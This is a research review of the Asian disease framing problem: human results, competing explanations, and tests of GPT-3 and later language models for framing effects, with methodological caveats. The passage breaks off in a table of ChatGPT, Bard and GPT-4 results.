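# Do language models choose differently when lives saved are described as lives lost? The Asian disease problem tested on successive models

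## The disease problem and how a framing effect is measured in a model

The disease problem, often called the Asian disease problem, is a hypothetical choice between two public-health programmes. Psychologists use it to test whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Most groups of people do. Rachev, Han and colleagues, in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), call the problem the most popular task of its kind. Researchers have since given it to language models, the programs behind chatbots. People now ask these models for help with decisions, so it matters whether a change of wording changes the answer.

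### The problem and the 1981 result

Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), gave the problem to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, who filled in short questionnaires in class. The United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Two programmes are on offer, and the students are to take the scientific estimates of their consequences as exact. One group of 152 students chose between these two:

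- Program A: "200 people will be saved."
- Program B: a one-third probability of saving all 600 people, and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody.

Another group of 155 read the same story with these two:

- Program C: "400 people will die."
- Program D: a one-third probability that nobody will die, and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, the sure option. B and D are also the same programme, the risky option. The gain frame counts people saved, and the loss frame counts deaths.

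In the gain frame, 72% of the students chose the sure option, compared with 22% in the loss frame. The framing gap is the first percentage minus the second, here 50 percentage points, so a positive gap means that the sure option was more popular in the gain frame. Each student answered only one version, so the gap compares two groups and does not show how many students would have changed their answer if they had read the other wording.

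Researchers dispute why people do this, but they agree that the result looks bad for the view that people choose rationally. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge each outcome against a neutral starting point, playing safe when it looks like an improvement and gambling when it looks like a loss. Such choices violate description invariance, the principle that redescribing the same outcomes should not change a choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank this as the most widely accepted assumption behind the standard theory of choice, so basic that theorists usually leave it unstated. Their 1981 article compares framing to eyesight. Where a viewer stands may affect which of two mountains looks taller, but it should not determine which one a good judge of height concludes is taller.

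The principle only applies if the two wordings describe the same outcomes, which is open to some doubt. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Mandel and Kapler, in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018), describe an earlier experiment in which the usual effect appeared among people who read the number that way but not among people who read it as exact, so their own version of the problem says "exactly". The sure option is also incomplete. It mentions the 200 who live or the 400 who die, never both, while the gamble states both its good and bad results. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports that adding or removing half of an option's description can enlarge, eliminate or reverse the effect. Both ambiguities remain when a researcher gives a chatbot the 1981 text.

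### A gap is not always a reversal

In 1981 the majority preferred a different option in each frame, which is a preference reversal. A framing gap can be large without one. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) gives an example with a reversal and one without, from four scenarios built like the disease problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the sure option in 100% of gain-frame runs and 59% of loss-frame runs, a gap of 41 points, but the sure option had a majority in both frames. Qwen3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 98% to 28%, which is a reversal with a gap of 69 points (calculated before rounding).

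The distinction matters for theory. Mandel and Kapler imagine a large experiment in which 90% of people take the sure option in the gain frame and 75% take it in the loss frame. The gap may well be statistically significant, but three-quarters of those who read the loss frame did the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory predicts. A reversal can also involve a small gap, such as the 10 points between 55% and 45%. Readers therefore need to know both the size of the gap and whether the majority choice reversed.

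### Three different things called framing

In papers on language models, "framing" refers to at least three different manipulations, and much of the apparent disagreement between the papers comes from this.

The disease problem is an instance of risky-choice framing, which describes the same outcomes of a choice between a sure option and a gamble in different ways. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998), distinguished it from attribute framing, where the wording describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively. Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (2013), told some students that 70 of 100 patients got better on a medicine and told others that 30 of 100 did not. The students rated the medicine 4.36 on average with the first wording and 3.26 with the second, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very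 good). This task involves no choice or gamble, so a difference in a model's ratings would not measure its attitude to risk. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that an often-cited test of GPT-3.5 measured attribute framing. Zhang, Cui and colleagues, in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), study a related but separate effect by stating one probability as a chance of gain or a chance of loss and looking for changes in a model's advice.

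The reflection effect is easy to mistake for the framing effect in the disease problem, because in both people avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problems, 84% of respondents preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, while 87% of the same respondents preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. But gaining $240 and losing $750 are different outcomes, so treating them differently does not violate description invariance. Psychologists have confused the two effects as well. *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects* (Fagley, 1993) corrects an article that had mixed up the labels.

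The same confusion appears in work on models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), describe one of their manipulations as gain/loss framing "of otherwise identical prospects". In one of their problems, the choice is between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, and the loss version puts the word "Lose" in front of both, which changes the sign of the payoffs. A chooser who maximises expected payoff should take the gamble in the gain version, where it is worth 4,000 on average, and the certain loss of 3,500 in the loss version, where the gamble loses 4,000 on average. Switching options between versions is therefore correct here, whereas in the disease problem it is inconsistent.

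Their measure of consistency follows the same logic. If p(gain) and p(loss) are the shares of runs in which a model picks a given option in each version, the measure is 1 minus the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|. A model that switches completely between versions scores 1, the maximum. So would a person who took the certain 3,500 and then gambled to avoid losing it, which is the textbook human pattern. A low score is therefore not evidence of a framing gap in the disease problem, nor is a high score evidence against one.

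### How many lives does the wording cost?

In the standard problem, none on average. The sure option saves 200 people. The risky option saves 600 with probability one-third and nobody otherwise, so the expected number of survivors is

(1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200.

Someone who cared only about the expected number of survivors would have no reason to prefer either programme. Others might have a preference because they want to rule out the death of all 600, or because they think everyone deserves some chance of rescue. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore treat a sure choice in such a problem as a preference, without claiming it is the better choice. Having that preference in one frame and dropping it in the other violates description invariance.

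Tversky and Kahneman observe that anyone who ranked options strictly by expected value would satisfy invariance automatically. This is true of the ranking, since the two options tie in either wording. But a chooser still has to pick one, and could break the tie by any rule, including one that responds to the word "die", without lowering the expected number of lives saved.

Now change one number. Suppose the sure option saves 250 people (so that 350 die) and the gamble stays as it was. The sure option is now better by 50 expected lives, and a chooser who takes it in the gain frame and gambles in the loss frame throws those 50 away whenever the problem mentions deaths. If a group kept the 1981 percentages, the expected number of survivors would be

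- gain frame: 0.72 × 250 + 0.28 × 200 = 236
- loss frame: 0.22 × 250 + 0.78 × 200 = 211.

The loss frame reduces the expected number of lives saved by 25, which is the framing gap (0.50) multiplied by the difference between the options (50 lives). In the original problem, both options save the same expected number of people, so a framing gap of any size has no effect on that number. If the sure option saved only 150 people, the gamble would save 50 more on average, and the gain frame would be the one that reduced the expected number of lives saved.

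The standard problem cannot show whether people or models would keep the same gap if the options differed in expected lives saved. A chooser might follow the wording only when nothing else separates the options. Exact ties must be rare outside questionnaires, but a strong framing effect in a tied case is at least a reason to test near-ties.

A framing gap measures whether a model's attitude to risk changes when the same outcomes are described differently, so it is limited as evidence of how much the model cares about people. If a model chooses to save 200 people for certain, but gambles when that option is described as 400 deaths, the switch doesn't show that the model is indifferent to human life or confused about it. Both programmes save the same number of people on average, so a model could give great weight to every life and still show a gap of 100 points, while a model that gave lives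 no weight and tossed a coin would show no gap. Learning how a model values lives would require problems in which the options differ in the average number of people saved. In the 1981 problem, that number is the same for both options by design.

### Putting the problem to a model

A researcher sends the model one version of the problem, asks for a choice and records it. The researcher repeats this many times in both frames.

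Each run should be a new conversation, which is the nearest equivalent to Tversky and Kahneman's use of separate groups. Otherwise the model's earlier answer becomes part of its input, and the model may repeat that answer or correct for the change of frame.

Researchers need to repeat each prompt because the same model can give different answers to it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. At a temperature setting of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely pieces, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Temperature can therefore change the measured framing effect. Suppose a model answers directly with a letter and gives the sure option a probability of 90% in the gain frame and 60% in the loss frame. At temperature 1 its choices will show a gap of about 30 points,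 but at temperature 0 it will choose the sure option every time in both frames and show no gap. If the probabilities were 60% and 40%, temperature 0 would turn a 20-point gap into a 100-point one. Chandramouli and Gernand, like Ge and colleagues, use temperature 1. Bose, in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), uses 0.7 and describes this as an ad hoc choice that lets repeated runs vary.

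The number of repeats needed depends on the precision wanted. Ge and colleagues query each model 10 times per condition and report that going to 50 made little qualitative difference. Chandramouli and Gernand run each version of each scenario 30 times, which gives 120 runs per frame over four topics. If a model takes the sure option half the time, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way with 30 runs and 9 with 120. More runs reduce only the uncertainty about the prompt being repeated, so Chandramouli and Gernand also use paraphrases. They also write each topic in both frames. In their original set, the outbreak was always framed as a gain and the wildfire always as a loss, so a difference between the two could have come from the topic.

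Repeated runs of one model are an odd substitute for a group of people. If 72% of 152 students choose the sure option, each student may be firm in that choice, whereas a model that chooses it in 72% of runs is giving different answers to the same question. A model can therefore match the human percentages without behaving like any individual person.

The order of the options can also affect the choice. Tversky and Kahneman listed the sure option first in both frames, and Mandel and Kapler cite a study in which people tended to favour whichever option came first. Models can also favour an option because of its position, sometimes strongly, so most careful studies randomise the order or run the problem in both orders. If a model always picks the first option, its percentages under a fixed order measure only that habit. Randomising the order makes it choose the sure option about half the time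 in both frames, and only a breakdown by order will show that it ignored the content.

Some studies also measure the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, which can shift between frames much more than its choices do. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each listed option and counts the most likely one as its choice. Its choices barely changed between the frames, but the probability of the risky option moved by 34 points.

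### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of a test or discussion of its expected result in a model's training data, is a problem that hardly arises with a classroom of students in 1981. The disease problem is in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of articles, usually with the percentages. Bose notes that models have been trained on detailed descriptions of the very experiments that researchers run on them. A model that produces the human pattern may be responding to the wording or reproducing what the textbooks report. Contamination could also hide an effect, because much of what people write about the problem explains that the two versions are equivalent and that switching is an error.

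The usual remedy is a new-scenario variant, which keeps the problem's structure but invents new content. Bose replaces the disease outbreak with fictional logistics failures. This helps only partly, because nobody outside the companies can check what text a model was trained on, and the new story changes the stakes as well as how familiar the problem is. If the gap disappears when lives become shipments, the model may have been recalling the original problem, or it may respond differently when shipments are at stake.

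### What the results can look like

Five patterns can come out of such a test. The first row below is the 1981 result and the other numbers are invented.

| Pattern | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like gap | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Larger gap | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| No gap, balanced choices | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ceiling result | 100% | 100% | 0 |
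| Reversed effect | 40% | 80% | −40 |

The effect is reversed when a model chooses the sure option more often if the outcomes are described as deaths, since people choose it less often under that wording. Some researchers call this overcorrection, but the percentages alone are not enough to show that the model is correcting for the framing effect.

The two kinds of zero gap deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because each has more than one possible cause. Balanced choices may come from a model with no preference, or from one that always picks the first option on a randomised list. In a ceiling result, the model picks the same option almost every time, whether that is the safe one or the risky one. The wording may have no influence, or it may have a considerable influence that is too weak to overturn a strong preference. Counting choices cannot show which is the case. A small sample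 also cannot establish that a gap is absent, so Chandramouli and Gernand count a gap as negligible only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies within 10 points of zero.

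## What people do with the problem, and competing explanations

Later experiments nearly always find the effect in people, but at roughly half to two-thirds the size of the 50-point gap found in 1981. That makes the 1981 result, though the best known, a poor benchmark for a model. Psychologists also disagree about the cause of the effect, which matters here because some of the proposed causes are easier to learn from text than others.

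### How large the effect is in people

Most published estimates are standardised effect sizes, which let researchers pool experiments that used different measures. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Cohen's h does a similar job for percentages:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who choose the sure option in the gain frame and the loss frame. The 1981 percentages give an h of 1.05. An h of 0.6 corresponds to shares of about 65% and 35%, a gap of 30 points.

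*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects the main estimates, several of them Kühberger's own. His 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an effect size of d = 0.31. Twenty years later, he and Steiger repeated and extended it, this time correcting for publication bias (significant results being more likely to be published), and the estimate rose to 0.52. Such a correction normally lowers an estimate, and Kühberger infers from the increase that framing research has no publication bias. But an increase that large also suggests that the average depends a good deal on the method and on which experiments are included. Effects in the later analysis ranged from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the task and design.

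Estimates from tasks close to the disease problem agree more closely. In the 2014 Many Labs project, 36 research teams ran the same experiment and pooled all their results, finding an effect size of d = 0.60. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts that effect at between 53% and 67% of the original. Kühberger also cites an experiment by DeKay and colleagues that varied the amounts, the probabilities, the order of the options and whether lives, money, animals or crops were at stake. The gap averaged about 26 points and persisted across almost all of these changes.

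*Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) compared online participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, with those from Prime Panels, which recruits from market-research panels. The table shows the results beside those of the 1981 experiment and a 1999 meta-analysis of similar tasks.

| Study | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Framing gap |
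|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 307 students | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Meta-analysis of over 40 studies, cited by Kühberger | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Chandler and colleagues, 446 people on Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 33 |
| Chandler and colleagues, 534 people on Prime Panels | 64% | 37% | 27 |

The majority choice still differs between the frames in every row, so the preference reversal persists, although the gap has shrunk. Chandler and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a short vocabulary test at the start from these figures. The 248 people on Prime Panels who failed it, many of whom also missed later attention checks, still showed a gap of 22 points.

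During the pandemic, researchers could try the problem on people living through an outbreak. The COVIDiSTRESS survey, which recruited through social media in the spring of 2020, asked participants to imagine the disease threatening their own country. In *To save or lose?* (2022), Im and Chen analysed 102,830 responses from 49 countries and found the effect in every country, with an overall h of 0.612. Rachev and colleagues obtained a d of 0.69 from 88,181 responses to the same survey, so the two papers are not independent replications. Rachev and colleagues also found that the effect was slightly larger among people who reported more stress.

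Gaines got a different result in the autumn of 2020. He asked 1,000 Americans to imagine running their state's pandemic policy, with 600 deaths a week if all restrictions ended. The gap was about 5 points and not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people choose more carefully when the problem is real to them, but his data give little support for this. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID and 6 among those who did not, although the first group was too small for a firm conclusion. His wording may also have reduced the gap. The gain version described saving "200 of those 600 people", which Gaines concedes accidentally made it easier to see that the options were equal. He also collected 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the 1981 effect, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs result.

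*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) has the most recent large sample, collected for a project on simulating individual people with language models. In it, 2,058 Americans answered the same version of the problem twice, about three weeks apart, and the effect appeared both times. Participants rated their preference between the programmes on a six-point scale, so the result is a difference in average ratings and cannot be read as a framing gap.

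A fair human comparison for a model is therefore a gap of about 20 to 35 points, with the majority choice changing between frames. Chandramouli and Gernand measured a gap of 69 points in Qwen3 235B, about twice the top of that range. A model with a gap of 25 points would show about half the effect found in the 1981 students, but would be ordinary compared with most groups tested since.

### People who have met the problem before

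Contamination also affects human studies, since many regular participants in online research have already seen the famous problems. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) found that the most active 5.7% of Mechanical Turk workers completed 42.2% of the tasks in their records. When Chandler and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen the disease problem before, 25.3% said yes on Mechanical Turk, compared with 6.9% on Prime Panels.

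Prior exposure made no detectable difference to the effect. When Chandler and colleagues removed the experienced workers from the Mechanical Turk sample, the percentages changed by less than half a point. In the same study, prior exposure did make the effect smaller for the trolley problem, a choice about killing one person to save five.

Rachev and colleagues had far more people to compare. They found that the framing effect was about a fifth smaller, in log odds, among the 6,946 respondents who recognised the disease problem than among the 69,370 who did not. This is compatible with Chandler and colleagues' finding, because their estimate was so imprecise that a reduction of this size is well within its margin of error. Familiarity probably weakens the effect a little but leaves most of it in place.

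This is only mildly reassuring about models, because a language model has probably read both versions side by side, along with the published result. A participant in an earlier experiment probably saw one version and may never have learned the experiment's purpose.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explain people's choices with prospect theory, which they published in 1979. In this theory, each further step away from a neutral reference point matters less than the one before. The difference between 0 and 100 lives saved feels larger than the difference between 500 and 600, and the same holds for deaths.

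In the gain frame, the reference point is that all 600 people die, and the options are improvements on it. In the loss frame, the reference point is that nobody dies. The square root is a convenient stand-in for the value function, because it rises more and more slowly. The options then have these values:

- gain frame, sure option: √200 = 14.1
- gain frame, risky option: 1/3 × √600 = 8.2
- loss frame, sure option: −√400 = −20
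- loss frame, risky option: 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3

The sure option has the higher value in the gain frame, but the gamble has the higher value in the loss frame, where its −16.3 is less bad than the sure option's −20. Any curve that flattens in this way gives the same ordering. A straight line would make the options tie in both frames, at 200 saved or 400 lost.

Loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, isn't needed to explain the framing effect. It makes losses weigh more than gains of the same size, perhaps twice as much. But doubling both values in the loss frame gives −40 for the sure option and −32.7 for the gamble, so the gamble still has the higher value. A model could therefore show the framing effect without being loss-averse. The full theory also replaces the stated probabilities with decision weights. A two-thirds chance usually counts for somewhat less than two-thirds, which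 makes the gamble a little more attractive in the loss frame.

Kühberger points out that the problem contains no real gains, since lives can only be lost, so prospect theory's explanation depends entirely on readers taking their reference point from the words "saved" and "die". He also notes that the theory, taken literally, predicts that everybody will choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, a gap of 100 percentage points. No human group comes close, and the theory does not explain why some people choose otherwise. He objects that researchers usually test the percentages against an even split and count any significant departure in the right direction as a success. If they tested against the predicted 100%, prospect theory would fail. Kühberger cites a 2023 comparison of four formal models by Huizenga and colleagues, in which a mixture of ideas from different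 models best described most people.

### The "at least" reading

Mandel argues that people respond sensibly to what they think the numbers mean. If they read both 200 saved and 400 dead as minimums, the sure option saves 200 or more in the gain frame and 200 or fewer in the loss frame. The gamble's numbers can't be read this way, because 600 is everybody. Preferring the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame is then rational, since the two sure options describe different outcomes.

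If this is right, adding the word "exactly" to the sure option should remove the effect. Mandel tested this with about 38 people in each condition. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", 59% and 43% did. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with so few people, a drop of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Even with "exactly", most people chose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

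Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect with the precise wording (*Exactly*, published on the research blog Data Colada as Joe and Leif, 2013). They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the problem in his classes every year with "exactly" in the text. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame, a gap of 38 points.

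The loose reading therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, since the effect in the earlier experiment that Mandel and Kapler describe depended on how people read the number. But those people were not randomly assigned a reading, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning who sees the added word is the better test, and the results from larger samples went against Mandel's explanation.

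### Fuzzy-trace theory

Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory is a greater challenge to prospect theory. In this theory, people decide based on the gist of the options and largely ignore the exact numbers. They start with the crudest distinction, such as some versus none, and use finer ones only if that doesn't separate the options.

In the gain frame, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved, or nobody will". The gamble adds the possibility that nobody is saved, so the sure option looks better. In the loss frame, the choice is between "some people will die" and "some people will die, or nobody will". Here the gamble adds the possibility that nobody dies, so the gamble looks better.

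Both theories predict the ordinary effect, but their predictions differ when the researcher deletes part of the gamble. Suppose the gain version mentions only the one-third probability that 600 people will be saved, and the loss version mentions only the two-thirds probability that 600 will die. Prospect theory predicts no change, because the omitted outcomes (nobody is saved in the gain version, nobody dies in the loss version) have a value of zero. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will disappear, because without those outcomes both options reduce to "some saved" in the gain version and "some die" in the loss version.

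Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from the United States and Germany. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated it with 1,119 people in China. Both teams used four scenarios about contaminated water, engineered crops, diseased fish and an endangered forest. They also tried the opposite deletion, keeping only the outcomes in which nobody is saved or nobody dies.

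| Description of the gamble | Framing gap, Kühberger and Tanner | Framing gap, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31 | 21 |
| Zero outcomes removed | −4 | −4 |
| Only zero outcomes kept | 55 | 46 |

The effect disappeared without the zero outcomes, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. Neither of the small negative gaps was statistically significant. Both theories predict the large gap in the last row, so that row does not distinguish between them. Zhou and colleagues then changed the gamble's chance of success to 25%, 47% and 72%, and the zero-outcome result held each time.

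Their last experiment also bears on whether the wording still matters when one option saves more people on average. People chose between a drug that would protect the health of 10 sick children for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of protecting all the sick children. With 32 sick children, the gamble protects 8 on average, so the sure option is better. But 70% of people chose the gamble in the loss frame, compared with 44% in the gain frame. Their choices would therefore protect an average of 8.6 children with the loss wording and 9.1 with the gain wording. With 48 sick children, the gamble was the better option, and the share choosing it still differed by 20 points between the frames. The wording therefore affects choices even when one option is better on average, at least when the difference is about a fifth.

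A weakness of the deletion test is that shortening the gamble also makes it ambiguous. A reader told only of a one-third chance that everybody will be saved may not assume that everybody dies otherwise. If some might survive anyway, the gamble is better than the full version. In the loss frame, readers may assume some deaths in the unmentioned one-third, which makes the gamble worse. Zhou and colleagues found shifts in these directions, with the share choosing the gamble rising from 44% to 57% in the gain frame and falling from 65% to 54% in the loss frame. Their result counts against the simple version of prospect theory, but people could have produced it by filling in the missing outcomes in these ways, without reducing anything to a gist.

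Another way to make the descriptions match is to have the sure option state both how many people will be saved and how many will die. Kühberger cites an experiment by Druckman in which the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. He adds that it is unclear whether the second verb or the second number was responsible. The paper on mismatched descriptions attributes only part of the framing effect to leaving out such information, as its title indicates.

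### What each account predicts for a language model

A system that has learned only from text could acquire any of these tendencies, though some more easily than others. The "at least" reading is a habit of language that a model learns directly from how people use numbers in sentences. The gist account also applies easily to models, because phrases such as "nobody will die" have strong associations in ordinary writing, and a model could respond to them without working out any quantities.

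Prospect theory is harder to apply to language models because it describes how people feel about successive gains and losses. A model has no obvious reason to find the last hundred of 600 deaths less terrible than the first hundred. But people's choices and arguments presumably reflect that feeling, so a model trained to predict what people write could reproduce the pattern without having the feeling.

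A model might also simply recall the published result, and that possibility needs its own prediction. Three changes to the problem would help to separate the four explanations:

| Change | Prospect theory | "At least" reading | Fuzzy-trace theory | Recall | Result in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "exactly" to the sure option | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains | Remained in the larger samples |
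| Remove the zero outcomes | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Disappeared |
| New story and numbers, full wording | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Remained |

The predictions assume that only one explanation applies. If more than one does, the gaps would shrink but not disappear. The entry for the "at least" reading in the second row also assumes that a model reads the sure option's number loosely but fills in the missing outcomes correctly. A researcher can check both assumptions by asking the model, in separate conversations, how many people it expects to survive under each option.

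Recall and prospect theory make the same predictions in the first two rows. If a model still showed a gap after both deletions from the 1981 text, it might be valuing lives as prospect theory describes or recalling the textbook result. To find out which, the researcher would have to make the same deletions in an unfamiliar scenario. The test also requires a model that shows a gap before the deletions, so it cannot explain a ceiling result.

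## Early replications, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The first language models that researchers tested mostly changed their answers with the wording, as people do. Six papers published between 2022 and 2025 report framing effects in GPT-3, its successors or their competitors, but only two of them gave a model the disease problem, so the evidence on that problem is limited. The other four used money gambles, ratings of a medicine, advice about surgery and a decision about genetic testing.

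### GPT-3 on a short version of the problem

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave the disease problem to davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 continues the text it is given, so they ended their four-line prompt with "Answer: Option" and the model supplied the letter. They asked it to imagine 600 people affected by a deadly disease. Under the sure option, exactly 200 people would be saved or, in the loss frame, exactly 400 would die. The description of the gamble included both possible outcomes.

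Jones and Steinhardt also varied the numbers, using eight population sizes, from 60 to 6,000, and eleven values for the share of people the sure option saves, from one-sixth to five-sixths. The gamble's chance of saving everybody always equalled that share, so the two options had the same expected number of survivors in every prompt. Each combination appeared in both frames, with the gamble labelled A or B and listed first or second, for a total of 8 × 11 × 2 × 4 = 704 prompts. This meant that a habit of picking the first option, or the letter A, could not produce a gap between the frames.

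The table gives the percentage of prompts in which GPT-3 chose the risky option, so the framing gap is the loss-frame figure minus the gain-frame figure.

| Share saved by the sure option | Risky option, gain frame | Risky option, loss frame | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one-half | 11.3% | 60.0% | 49 |
| One-half | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25 |
| Above one-half | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9 |
| All shares | 45.4% | 74.1% | 29 |
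| Students in 1981 (one-third) | 28% | 78% | 50 |

The first row comes closest to the 1981 problem. It shows a preference reversal, and its gap is almost identical to the students' and larger than the 20 to 35 points usual in later groups of people. But the row averages five shares, so 11.3% and 60.0% are not the results for one-third alone. The 29-point gap across all shares matches the later human experiments only by coincidence, because it averages a large gap at low shares with a small one at high shares.

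The word "exactly" in the prompts also makes the "at least" reading an unlikely explanation of GPT-3's gap.

When the sure option saved more than half of the people, GPT-3 mostly gambled in both frames. For example, if the sure option saves 480 of 600 people, the gamble has a four-fifths chance of saving all 600. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that the gamble seems less risky when it will probably succeed, and that people might choose it too. But the standard deviation of the number of survivors, a common measure of risk, is the same for a four-fifths chance of success as for a one-fifth chance. It equals 600√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success, which is 240 in both cases.

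The gamble's likelier outcome changes when its chance of success passes one-half. Above that point it will probably save everybody, which is better than saving 480, and below it the gamble will probably save nobody. A model that chose by the likelier outcome would switch to the gamble at about one-half whatever the wording, and GPT-3's choices in the gain frame look much like that. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the loss frame GPT-3 chose the gamble in 60% of prompts where the chance was below one-half.

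Prospect theory, by contrast, predicts that a chooser will still take the sure option in the gain frame. With a square-root value curve, that option is worth √480 = 21.9 and the gamble 4/5 × √600 = 19.6. The theory usually gives high probabilities less than their full weight, which widens the difference. GPT-3 therefore reproduced the human result near the original numbers but elsewhere departed from the standard explanation of that result. Recall of the textbook finding doesn't fit well either, because a model that had only learned to play safe with "saved" and gamble with "die" would have kept doing so at four-fifths.

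In the gain frame, the share of risky choices rose by 73 points between the low and high odds of success, so the odds affected GPT-3 more than the wording did. An experiment that used only the 1981 numbers would have missed this. Jones and Steinhardt conclude that a model could be a cheap source of ideas about human choice, and that repeating the original study on people, but with higher odds of success, might give a different result. The experiment is a reasonable suggestion, but GPT-3's answers are not themselves evidence about people.

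Most of their paper concerns Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and uses "framing" in yet another sense. They placed an irrelevant function before a programming task and found that Codex often copied a line from it. With one such line, the share of tasks Codex solved fell from 32.9% to 2.4%. This experiment tested distraction by irrelevant text and involved no choice between a sure option and a gamble.

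### Money gambles and altered puzzles

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve well-known problems from psychology, but not the disease problem, so it is a mistake to cite the study as a replication of it. Three of the problems concerned probability, three choosing what to ask or test, and three cause and effect, while the other three were trick questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023.

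Binz and Schulz report a framing effect in a separate set of money gambles based on Kahneman and Tversky's work. They compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the options in pairs of problems. One pair offered a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, first as gains and then as losses. GPT-3 assigned the certain option a probability of 72% for gains and 31% for losses. This is the reflection effect, and it appeared in nearly all the pairs that compared gains with losses.

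One pair does resemble the disease problem. In the first version, the player receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the player receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves the player with $1,500, and the gamble gives an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-3 gave the sure option a probability of 48% in the gain version and 38% in the loss version. People's choices shift in the same direction, but GPT-3 favored the gamble in both versions. The 10-point gap is much smaller than the one Jones and Steinhardt found with lives, but the studies differ in many ways, so the stakes may not be the reason.

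The study's most useful result for the disease problem came from altering famous puzzles. GPT-3 had answered all twelve originals as a person might, six of them correctly. Binz and Schulz then made small changes to some of them:

- In a puzzle about a town where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, they asked for the probability that the cab in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 0.2.
- In Wason's card puzzle, the solver must decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7, which most people miss. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, it answered A and K.
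- They changed the bat-and-ball question to say that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat. GPT-3 still replied that the ball costs $0.10, the usual wrong answer to the original.

They also turned a puzzle about poisonous pills into one about a machine, and GPT-3 contradicted itself.

The altered bat question makes no sense, and a person reading quickly might also miss the change. The card puzzle is better evidence that GPT-3 relied on memory, because the order of the cards doesn't affect the answer. A model that had worked out the logic should have given the same answer after the cards were reordered, but one that had memorized the published solution with the usual order might not have. Binz and Schulz conclude that famous problems alone cannot show whether GPT-3 reasons or repeats its training text. This concern also applies to the disease problem, which is at least as famous as most of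 these.

### ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave chatbots the disease problem in close to its original wording. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard in March 2023, then tested both again in August and added GPT-4. They recorded one answer per frame from each chatbot on each date, ten in all.

| Chatbot | Date | Gain frame | Loss frame |
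|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | March 2023 | Sure | Risky |
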